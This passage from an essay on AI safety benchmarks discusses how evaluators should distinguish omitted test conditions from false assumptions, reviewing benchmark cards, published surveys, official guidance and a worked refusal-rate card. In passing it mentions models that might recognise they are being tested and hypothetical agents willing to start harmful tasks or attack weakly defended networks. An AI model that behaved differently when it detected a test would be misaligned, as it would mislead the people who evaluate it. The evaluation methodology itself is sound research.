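Táíwò's view supports applying the retraction test to claims instead of test runs. It doesn't excuse the evaluators, though, because they are researchers and do make claims. Táíwò also accepts that when a model is meant to describe something accurately, readers have grounds to take the omission of a feature as a claim that the feature is unimportant. Developers usually publish safety scores to describe how a product will behave, so their readers have grounds to interpret omissions this way.

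### Four hard cases

We now have several ways to tell an omission from a false assumption, and they can disagree. Ducheyne's definition depends on whether the test contains something false in place of the real condition. On Hancox-Li's view, we have to ask whether the missing condition matters for the purpose at hand. Rice's argument suggests asking whether its absence distorts what remains. The retraction test compares the truth with a claim. Four invented cases show where the answers differ:

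- A simulated network has no defenders. The evaluator claims that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network. A bank with a good security team wants to know whether it is in danger.
- A chatbot runs with an empty system prompt. The evaluator claims that it gives unsafe answers to 2% of ordinary questions. A hotel wants to use the chatbot with a system prompt about breakfast times and polite greetings, which makes no difference to how safe the answers are.
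- An agent's simulated tool reports success every time, although the real tool often fails. The evaluator claims that the agent starts on 30% of the harmful tasks it receives, where starting means using the tool once. A developer wants to know how willing the agent is to do harm.
- A refusal test consists of single messages. The evaluator claims that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. A developer is deciding whether to release it as a chatbot for long conversations.

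| Simplification | Ducheyne | Hancox-Li | Rice | Retraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenders | False assumption | False assumption | False assumption | Omission |
| Empty system prompt | False assumption | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| Tool that always succeeds | False assumption | Omission | False assumption | Omission |
| Single messages | Unclear | False assumption | Omission | False assumption |

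The claim about the undefended network passes the retraction test because it covers only weakly defended networks. The evaluator would not have to withdraw it even if everything said about the bank is true. The other verdicts differ because they compare the test with the bank. If the bank treated the result as an answer to its own question, the bank would be making the false assumption.

The empty system prompt is a false assumption only under Ducheyne's definition, because the hotel's prompt has some length and the test's has none. This seems a poor reason to distrust the result. Under the other definitions, the verdict depends on what the hotel writes in its prompt. Adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered unsafe behaviour somewhat in SafePro, and an instruction never to refuse a guest might raise it.

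The agent decides whether to start a task before the tool has returned anything, so the fact that the tool always succeeds can't affect the 30% figure. But because the tool never returns an error, the evaluator can't see whether the agent would give up after one or try something more drastic. If she had claimed that the agent completes 30% of harmful tasks, the retraction test would also have found a false assumption.

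Ducheyne's definition gives no clear answer for the refusal test because it depends on what the test is meant to represent. A single message is the wrong length if the test represents a whole conversation, but if it represents only the opening, the length is right and the rest is simply left out. Rice's criterion gives a reassuring answer, since the model writes its first reply before any later message exists, so the missing messages can't have distorted it. (People who plan to escalate may open with something innocent, so the harmful messages in the test may not resemble their opening ones.) But the claim is about all harmful requests, and it is false if the model refuses less often later in a conversation.

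Levy's account of idealization isn't in the table because it depends on what the designers knew, which none of the four cases specifies.

The disagreements matter less than they seem to, because the criteria help with different decisions. An evaluator needs the retraction test to decide what she can truthfully write. Anyone acting on her result also has to consider the purpose, as the bank should. Rice's criterion indicates how much work a repair would take. An evaluator can repair the refusal test by keeping her figure for opening messages and adding tests of later ones, but she would need an entirely new test for the undefended network.

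### Two laboratories

The retraction test applies to a claim's wording, but readers also draw conclusions from what a claim leaves out. Two hypothetical laboratories, North and South, sell similar chatbots worldwide. Each sends its model the same 500 harmful requests, all single messages in English, and each model refuses 490.

North publishes this: "Our model refused 98% of 500 harmful requests. All were single messages in English. We have not tested other languages or longer conversations." South publishes only this: "Our model refused 98% of the harmful requests in our safety tests."

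South's sentence is true, and it would stay true if South added that the requests were in English. By the retraction test, South has only omitted something. But suppose a hospital manager in Addis Ababa reads the sentence and concludes that the chatbot will refuse nearly all harmful requests from her patients, who write in Amharic. If the chatbot does worse in Amharic, she believes something false, although South never asserted it.

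People form such beliefs because they expect a speaker to mention whatever matters. An estate agent who praises a house's new kitchen, knowing that the house has no roof, hasn't lied, but the buyer will reasonably assume there is a roof. Philosophers of language, following Paul Grice, call this kind of suggestion an implicature. Unlike an assertion, an implicature can be cancelled without contradiction, as when the agent adds that the house has no roof. South could add North's other two sentences without contradicting anything it had published, so its silence isn't strictly an assertion.

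Reasonable readers will take South to imply different things, depending on what they know about such tests. Another evaluator knows that many of them consist of short messages in English, so she will probably take South's figure to apply to those. The hospital manager doesn't know this. She is reading a document that a company published to show that its product, which is on sale in her city, is safe. She can fairly conclude that the figure applies to her patients, or at least that South has no reason to doubt that it does.

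A suspicious reader might draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose that 100 laboratories sell chatbots in Ethiopia and 50 of them test in Amharic. Thirty get good results and publish them. The 20 with bad results keep quiet, as do the 50 that never tested. Of the 70 silent laboratories, 20 (about 29%) are hiding a bad result. A reader who knew these numbers would take South's silence as a warning. Readers can therefore interpret silence in different ways, and a laboratory that keeps quiet can't control which interpretation they choose.

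South can, however, predict how a reader like the hospital manager will interpret its report. It knows that she can't see the prompts and may act on the figure. Its silence therefore has nearly the same effect as a false statement, and it seems right to hold South responsible for her mistake. The retraction test can account for this if we apply it to what a reasonable reader would conclude as well as to the report's wording. The manager would have to withdraw her conclusion on learning that the tests were in English, whereas a reader of North's report wouldn't have drawn it.

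If South has tested its model in Amharic and found that it often helps with harmful requests, South is deceiving its readers. If it has never tested the model in Amharic, it is misleading them about how much it knows, which is less serious but leaves the hospital manager just as badly informed.

North's statement could also mislead, because it names two gaps and a reader may take these to be the only ones. If North also ran its tests without a system prompt, someone could reasonably infer from the list that the prompt was realistic. Adding the prompt to the list doesn't fully solve this, because any list will omit some gaps, and readers could make the same inference about those.

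Tharp faced a similar choice with her map. She placed its legend partly over an area with almost no soundings, and suggested drawing mermaids and shipwrecks beside it, as old mapmakers did, to hint that some of the map was guesswork. Heezen refused. The drawings would have warned readers without listing every unsounded mile, but they wouldn't have shown which mountains were guesses. The hospital manager needs more than a general warning. North has to tell her about the conditions that she would otherwise take for granted and that could change her decision. These include the language of the requests, but not the colour of the evaluator's keyboard.

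## How benchmark designers record what they left out

The hospital manager could read about North's English-only requests in at least four documents. The first is the paper that a benchmark's designers usually publish, with a section on the benchmark's limitations. The second is the protocol for running the benchmark, which sets out how to choose the items, prompt the model and score its answers. The third, which only some benchmarks have, is a card, a form with the same questions for every benchmark. The fourth is the system card, where a model's developer reports the model's scores.

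A limitation can easily get lost among these documents. Designers choose what to put in a limitations section, so a reader can't tell whether they considered a condition they don't mention. A protocol might specify a temperature of zero and an empty system prompt, but only a reader who knows that products have system prompts will notice anything missing. A developer writing a system card has to summarise dozens of tests, often other people's, and decides which of their limitations to repeat. Omissions are easier to see on a form, because the reader can tell when the question about languages has been left blank.

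### From datasheets to benchmark cards

Researchers made documentation forms for data and models before they made any for benchmarks. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to document datasets, and in 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to describe models and their performance. Neither form quite suits a benchmark, which also has a scoring rule. A datasheet could describe 500 prompts perfectly and still omit that the benchmark counts an evasive answer as a refusal.

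In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) introduced a 30-field form for documenting benchmarks, with fields for languages, limitations and "out-of-scope uses". They tested it by interviewing benchmark users and by asking benchmark designers to check cards drafted automatically from published papers. They report that the cards helped users tell similar benchmarks apart and that designers viewed them favourably. But a card drafted from a paper can contain only the limitations the paper mentions, unless the designer adds more.

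One sample card describes BBQ, a test of social bias in answers to questions. Its limitations field usefully records that the test covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English. But its out-of-scope uses field lists "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is a misuse of a model rather than of the benchmark. To prevent a false conclusion, the field would have to name that conclusion, for example that a model with a good BBQ score is also unbiased in Hindi.

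In 2026 Raman and colleagues proposed another form in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They call it a BenchmarkCard, the same name Sokol and colleagues used, but list only datasheets, model cards and the later EvalCards as its predecessors. Sokol and colleagues' form is mainly a catalogue entry that helps people choose a benchmark, while the newer one is for checking whether a benchmark's assumptions hold in a particular deployment.

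### Six questions, answered twice

The benchmark's designer answers the newer card's questions once. Anyone thinking of deploying a model then fills in another column for their own use. Raman and colleagues' main example is the set of written medical cases from the Oxford trial:

| Question | Designer's answer | Does this hold in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Measuring how well a model identifies conditions and what to do about them | Patients will use the model as a medical assistant |
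| Who created the examples? | Seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience (three wrote them, four reviewed them) | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partially, since patients may leave out or misreport things |
| Does the model get one message or several? | One | No, patients have a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, patients decide |
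| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | How often the model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | No, the real outcome also depends on whether patients take the advice |

The designer's answers are facts about the test, so she can give them without predicting who will use the benchmark. The deployer knows how people will use the product but may know little about how the test worked. Finding a false assumption requires both kinds of knowledge, and the card brings them together.

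It doesn't separate false assumptions from omissions, though, because it has no space for the deployer's claim. Suppose a hospital uses the written cases only to eliminate models that know too little medicine. The hospital would answer "no" to the question about the number of messages, but this wouldn't contradict its conclusions. A hospital that expected 95% of its patients to learn what was wrong with them would also answer "no", but its expectation would be badly mistaken.

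The answers also don't show how much each difference matters. To the objection that a card only records what practitioners already know, Raman and colleagues rightly reply that practitioners may know that patients write differently from doctors without knowing whether this matters more than the number of messages. But practitioners can't learn this from the card alone. They would have to measure how much each difference lowers the score, as the staged evaluation described earlier requires.

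The six questions leave out several conditions that matter for safety, including language, system prompts, tools, safeguards and how often the evaluator repeated each prompt. The hospital manager in Addis Ababa could give the same six answers as one in Oxford. Raman and colleagues designed the card for healthcare and expect that their approach would need changes for fields such as law and finance.

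Raman and colleagues' second example compares medical licensing exams with real patients' records. The designer's column lists the intended use as guiding clinicians on which tests to run. Licensing boards write exams to assess people, so this intended use must come from whoever adopted the exam to test a language model. Raman and colleagues filled in the designer's column themselves in both examples. Someone who reuses an old exam will often have to do the same, without a designer to correct their answers.

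Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a card with each new benchmark, and that sites such as Hugging Face could publish cards alongside the data. Gaps that keep appearing on deployers' forms would show which benchmarks to build next. Cards could also help regulators decide who is liable when something goes wrong. If the designer wrote "one message" on the card and a hospital used the score to justify a chatbot for long conversations, the hospital couldn't easily blame the designer. The cards are still a proposal, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how they affect deployment.

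### Putting a number on a recorded condition

A refusal score usually gives no information about how often people make each kind of harmful request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, show how to add it:

estimated share of queries that get harmful help = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, using refusal rates from a published benchmark and the mix of queries in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. The last column here recalculates each result from the two published inputs:

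| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

The published result for violence can't be right, because it would mean the model helped with more requests than it received. Exchanging the shares of real queries in the last two rows reproduces the published results, so somebody probably swapped two numbers. The table doesn't show whether the shares or the results are in the wrong rows, so a reader can't tell whether violence or sexual content is the bigger problem. Readers can find the mistake only because Yu and colleagues published the inputs as well as the results.

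Another of their illustrations estimates what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiply five numbers, and only the model's failure rate (0.6%) comes from a benchmark. The others are the share of queries that try to trick the model into copying protected work (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the typical damages ($31,591). The product is about $14,000.

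Yu and colleagues had no figure for the share of queries that use a trick to obtain copyrighted text, so they used the share that use a trick for any purpose. This wrongly counts every such attempt as an attempt to violate copyright. Because they say what they did, anyone with better data can correct the estimate. If one attempt in 20 concerned copyright, for example, it would fall to about $700.

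### What official guidance asks for

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real conditions. Developers therefore have to do more than mention the differences between test and use. As the Network describes it, the requirement doesn't distinguish omissions from false assumptions. A developer could meet it either by making the test more realistic or by claiming less.

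The Network's own guide is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It advises them to define what they are measuring in advance, partly because this limits what they can claim from the results. It also advises them to state the scope, "acknowledge any excluded aspects", discuss the benchmark's limitations and consider whether its format reflects the intended use.

An evaluator who acknowledges an exclusion may still make a false assumption about it. For example, she could write that she tested only in English, then claim broadly that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. Such errors could be caught more reliably if the guide had evaluators state what they assume about each exclusion.

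Among other things, the Network's guide excludes tests of agents, safeguards and propensities; studies of how much a model helps people perform a task; and the interpretation of results. Most of the safety evaluations that have caused difficulty so far fall into one of these groups.

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide, published in July, builds on this draft, and the Network credits the draft with guiding three of its design principles, including that a test should reflect the conditions of use. A paper from November still cites the initial version.

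In November, NIST invited comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027. SI stands for superintelligence, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model, as in the trial with novices in a biology laboratory.

Yu and colleagues come closest to asking benchmark designers to record omissions and assumptions separately. They recommend that a benchmark's limitations section list the risks it covers, the risks it excludes and its assumptions about deployment. But the same condition, such as their example of manipulation over several messages, could be listed as either an excluded risk or an assumption about deployment, depending on what the benchmark's users claim.

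They also recommend recording details that designers often leave out of a protocol, such as the date of access, the exact system prompt and the version of the judge model. Without these details, nobody can compare the test with a deployment.

### How much designers write down

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to find out what they measure and report, and classified each by hand. They warn that their counts indicate trends and aren't precise.

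Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) come with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, usually a disclaimer, but Yu and colleagues write that only 72 (34%) "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". The phrase is ambiguous, but their examples, such as contaminated data, are weaknesses of tests, so they seem to be counting benchmarks whose designers name such weaknesses in their own tests.

They also found that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) test only isolated single messages. Only 72 benchmarks in the whole sample specify their blind spots, so at least 71 of the single-message benchmarks, about a third of the sample, don't. Their designers may have mentioned the single messages when describing the method, but the reader would have to work out why it mattered.

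Most of the benchmarks (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail. Yu and colleagues recommend calling the resulting percentage an "observed frequency", which is accurate for any set of prompts, instead of a probability of unsafe behaviour, which suggests that the prompts represent real use.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark designers about their work, four in industry and one in academia. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. The designers had worked on benchmarks for subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

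Participants often didn't know who used their benchmarks, or whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. Designers who don't know their users can't check whether those users are drawing the wrong conclusions from the benchmark. It would help if deployers filled in their columns and sent them back to the designers.

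The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their companies' safety decisions. They relied on internal evaluations that draw on red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback. These methods probably leave out fewer conditions of use, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't see what they omit. Li, Tang and colleagues want companies to publish at least a general description of how they evaluate safety.

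Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He estimates an expiry date for each set of prompts because he thinks a prompt stops being a fair test once developers can train on it. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating would take time and money and nobody had given them a reason to do it. A record of what a benchmark leaves out can become outdated even if the benchmark never changes. One participant gave the example of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which has recently become more common. A limitations section written before then would be unlikely to mention it.

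Li, Tang and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the five designers they interviewed may not be typical. The interviews show that designers can lose track of how people use their benchmarks, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens.

### Objections to keeping such records

Yu and colleagues accept that designers cannot list conditions nobody has thought of, and their review suggests that benchmarks rarely look for them. They classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing only for known risks with known triggers, and found two that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour.

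However, the objection doesn't apply to most of the gaps. Only five benchmarks covered problems that are well documented in other research but seldom appear in safety tests, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Designers can list these problems now. Other gaps, like the open internet connection in Irregular's hacking tests, become known only after something goes wrong, and designers can add them to the form then.

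A more serious problem is that people can state a limitation and still publish a headline that ignores it. One interview participant thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as publicity, which lets them say their product is fine. Another worried about a false sense of safety.

Even careful researchers can produce a misleading headline figure. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of chatbots' answers to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They report that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios involving a suicide attempt is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The difference arises because their estimate multiplies the quality of the answers by the number of teenagers who get them, and they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A parent could easily miss this and conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol gives much worse answers, but both models'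 answers fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases, and the estimated harm per conversation is lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.34 against 0.52).

Yu and colleagues explain the calculation and say that it doesn't estimate the probability of harm or how many people are harmed. This caveat is on the same page as the headline, but someone who repeats "14 times" will probably leave it out. A better approach is to put the limitation in the sentence people will quote, as AISI did when it said that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems. A journalist would have to cut words from that sentence to make it misleading.

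Developers also have reasons to keep parts of a test secret. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that models don't learn them in training. In some subjects the questions could also help someone do harm, so designers shouldn't be expected to publish everything in the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on one such test, DualChem, which Scale AI made with NIST's AI centre to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

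Benchmark designers can usually describe the test conditions without publishing the questions. Saying that a chemistry benchmark used single messages in English, with the filters off, reveals very little about chemistry. Disclosure is harder when a developer hasn't tested its safeguards in Amharic, since admitting this tells attackers where to try. But an attacker can find a weakness in Amharic by typing a few messages, whereas a hospital manager is unlikely to check. Hiding the gap would therefore mislead the manager more than it would hinder the attacker. If even the conditions are sensitive, a developer could show the full record to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's opinion of the safety claim.

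### A completed card for a refusal test

The card below is for an invented chatbot test. Unlike Raman and colleagues' form, it begins with the claim, because whether a gap is an omission or an assumption can depend on the claim.

Claim: "In our chatbot, the model refuses about 98% of the harmful requests that arrive as single messages."

Result: the model refused 490 of 500 requests.

| Condition | In the test | In use | Status |
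|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The chatbot's own | The same | Tested |
| Temperature | The chatbot's own setting | The same | Tested |
| Length of conversation | One message | Often more than ten | Omitted |
| Harmless requests | None | Most of the traffic | Omitted |
| What users do with the answers | No users | Unknown | Omitted |
| Language | English | 20% in other languages | Assumed to make no difference |
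| Kinds of harm | Ten, with 50 requests each | Unknown mix | Assumed to be the same mix |
| Wording | Written by staff | Written by users | Assumed to make no difference |
| Recognition of the test | Not measured | Probably rare | Assumed to make no difference |

Some of the assumptions may turn out to be true, and the developer can start with those that are cheapest to check. Suppose that all ten failures came from the 50 requests about violence. The model then refused 80% of those and 100% of the rest. If the chatbot's logs show that violence makes up 40% of harmful requests in use, the overall refusal rate is

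0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 100% = 92%.

The developer has to withdraw the 98% figure, but can correct it without running another test.

The card also has to change whenever the claim does. If the sales department shortens the claim to "refuses 98% of harmful requests", the developer is now assuming that the length of the conversation makes no difference. Somebody has to change that row of the card from an omission to an assumption before the brochure goes out.
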